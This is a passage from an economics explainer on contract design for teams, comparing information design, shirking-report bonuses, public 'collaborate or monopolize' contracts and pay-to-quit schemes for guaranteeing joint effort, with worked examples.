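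In the example, each member can be equally likely to come first or second. A member's work then adds 0.35 on average, so the average x on the projects where both work has to be below 0.35. The employer can therefore include almost five in seven of the hard projects. The messages can form a chain, like the numbers in the private contracts. The employer sends some messages only, or mostly, for easy projects, and their recipients work whatever the colleague does. Members who receive the next message can count on those recipients to work, and so on.

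| What members learn | Projects on which both work in the lowest equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Whether the project is easy or hard | 50% |
| The best public message | almost 60% |
| The best private messages | almost 86% |

If the employer could choose the equilibrium, no messages would be necessary, and both members would always work.

Morris and colleagues also show when it is best to have everyone take the same action. In games with a potential, and under some convexity conditions, everyone should take the high action on the largest set of cases in which doing so maximises the average potential. For the two members here, the potential is the chance of success minus x for each member who works. It is 0.1 if nobody works and 0.8 − 2x if both do, and these are equal at x = 0.35. In a supplement to the article, Morris and colleagues consider the stricter aim of making every equilibrium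 give the same outcome. This requires a strict form of sequential obedience and the corresponding condition for the low action.

As with private pay, this works only if the members trust the employer to follow the rule. An employer who always wants them to work would be tempted to treat every project as easy.

### Equal, public pay at almost the lowest cost

Several recent papers study how to guarantee joint work at close to the cost of partial implementation (4 in the running example) by offering options that nobody uses in equilibrium.

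*Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025) adds a bonus for proving that a colleague has shirked, payable only if the project succeeds. Suppose each member has a reward of 2.1, checking on the colleague costs 0.1 and detects shirking half the time, and the reporting bonus is 20. A member who expects the colleague to shirk now wants both to check and to work, since the bonus depends on success. Working and checking gives 0.3 × (2.1 + 10) − 1.1 = 2.53, while shirking without checking gives 0.21. Shirking is strictly dominated, so both work, nobody checks and the employer never pays the bonus.

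The bonus has to depend on success, because otherwise a member could shirk and still collect it. The scheme also seems vulnerable to collusion. If the members agreed that one would shirk and the other would report it, they would expect 3.16 between them, compared with 1.36 if both worked. The employer would need some way to stop them from sharing the bonus.

Another approach asks a member to give something up in public. Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, lets member 1 choose between "collaborate", which gives both members the same reward, and "monopolize", which gives member 1 a larger reward and member 2 nothing. Let the equal rewards be 2.1 and the larger one 5.5. Member 1's expected payoffs are:

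| Member 1's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Monopolize, then work alone | 0.65 |
| Collaborate, then shirk | at most 0.63 |
| Collaborate, then work alongside member 2 | 0.68 |

Choosing to collaborate therefore makes sense only for someone who intends to work. Member 2 can infer this and works too, so collaborating is the best choice. Yuan extends the scheme to any number of members and proves that only full effort survives the repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse). This requires more demanding reasoning than removing strictly dominated strategies. A bad equilibrium in the usual sense still exists. In this example, member 2's inference depends on a difference of 0.02, which higher equal rewards would widen.

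In the preliminary paper *Pay to Quit*, Park and Sohn (2026) apply a related idea to experts who know privately whether their part of a project needs repair. If the project succeeds, experts who opted out get a larger bonus than those who took part, so experts opt out if their part is fine or if they would otherwise shirk. Anyone who still takes part must be working, which encourages the others and lowers the rewards they need.

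### Is it too cautious to plan for the worst equilibrium?

The main objection to unique implementation is that members can talk to each other. With rewards of 2 each, joint work gives each member 0.6 and joint shirking only 0.2, so two colleagues who discuss the project would presumably agree to work, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Winter proves that equal rewards at the level of partial implementation are enough if groups of members can coordinate their choices. Paying 7 in total instead of 4 is then unnecessary, and so is paying members unequally. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, many groups also moved out of low effort after a pay rise that left the low equilibrium in place, even though their members couldn't talk.

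Yuan replies that this result assumes a strong cooperative culture. Promises are also weak evidence of what somebody will do. With rewards of 2.1, a member who intends to shirk expects 0.63 if the colleague works and 0.21 otherwise, and so has as much reason to promise to work as an honest member does. Yuan's scheme addresses this by lowering the payoff from making the announcement for anyone who plans to shirk. Talking is also likely to help two colleagues more than two hundred, since in a large team one doubtful member can make many others hesitate.

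Whether a principal plans for the worst equilibrium can also affect the choice between public and private contracts. According to *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025), a principal who ignores the risk of a bad equilibrium never does worse with public contracts than with private ones, but one who guards against that risk may strictly prefer private contracts.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Suppose that success is worth Y to the employer, and that rewards of 2 each lead to joint shirking with probability r. The expected profit is (0.8 − 0.7r)(Y − 4) with those rewards and 0.8(Y − 7) with rewards of 5 and 2. The more expensive scheme is better if

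r > 3.43/(Y − 4).

The chance of joint shirking would have to exceed 21 per cent for a project worth 20 and 3.6 per cent for one worth 100. With private contracts totalling 5.71, these thresholds fall to about 12 and 2 per cent.
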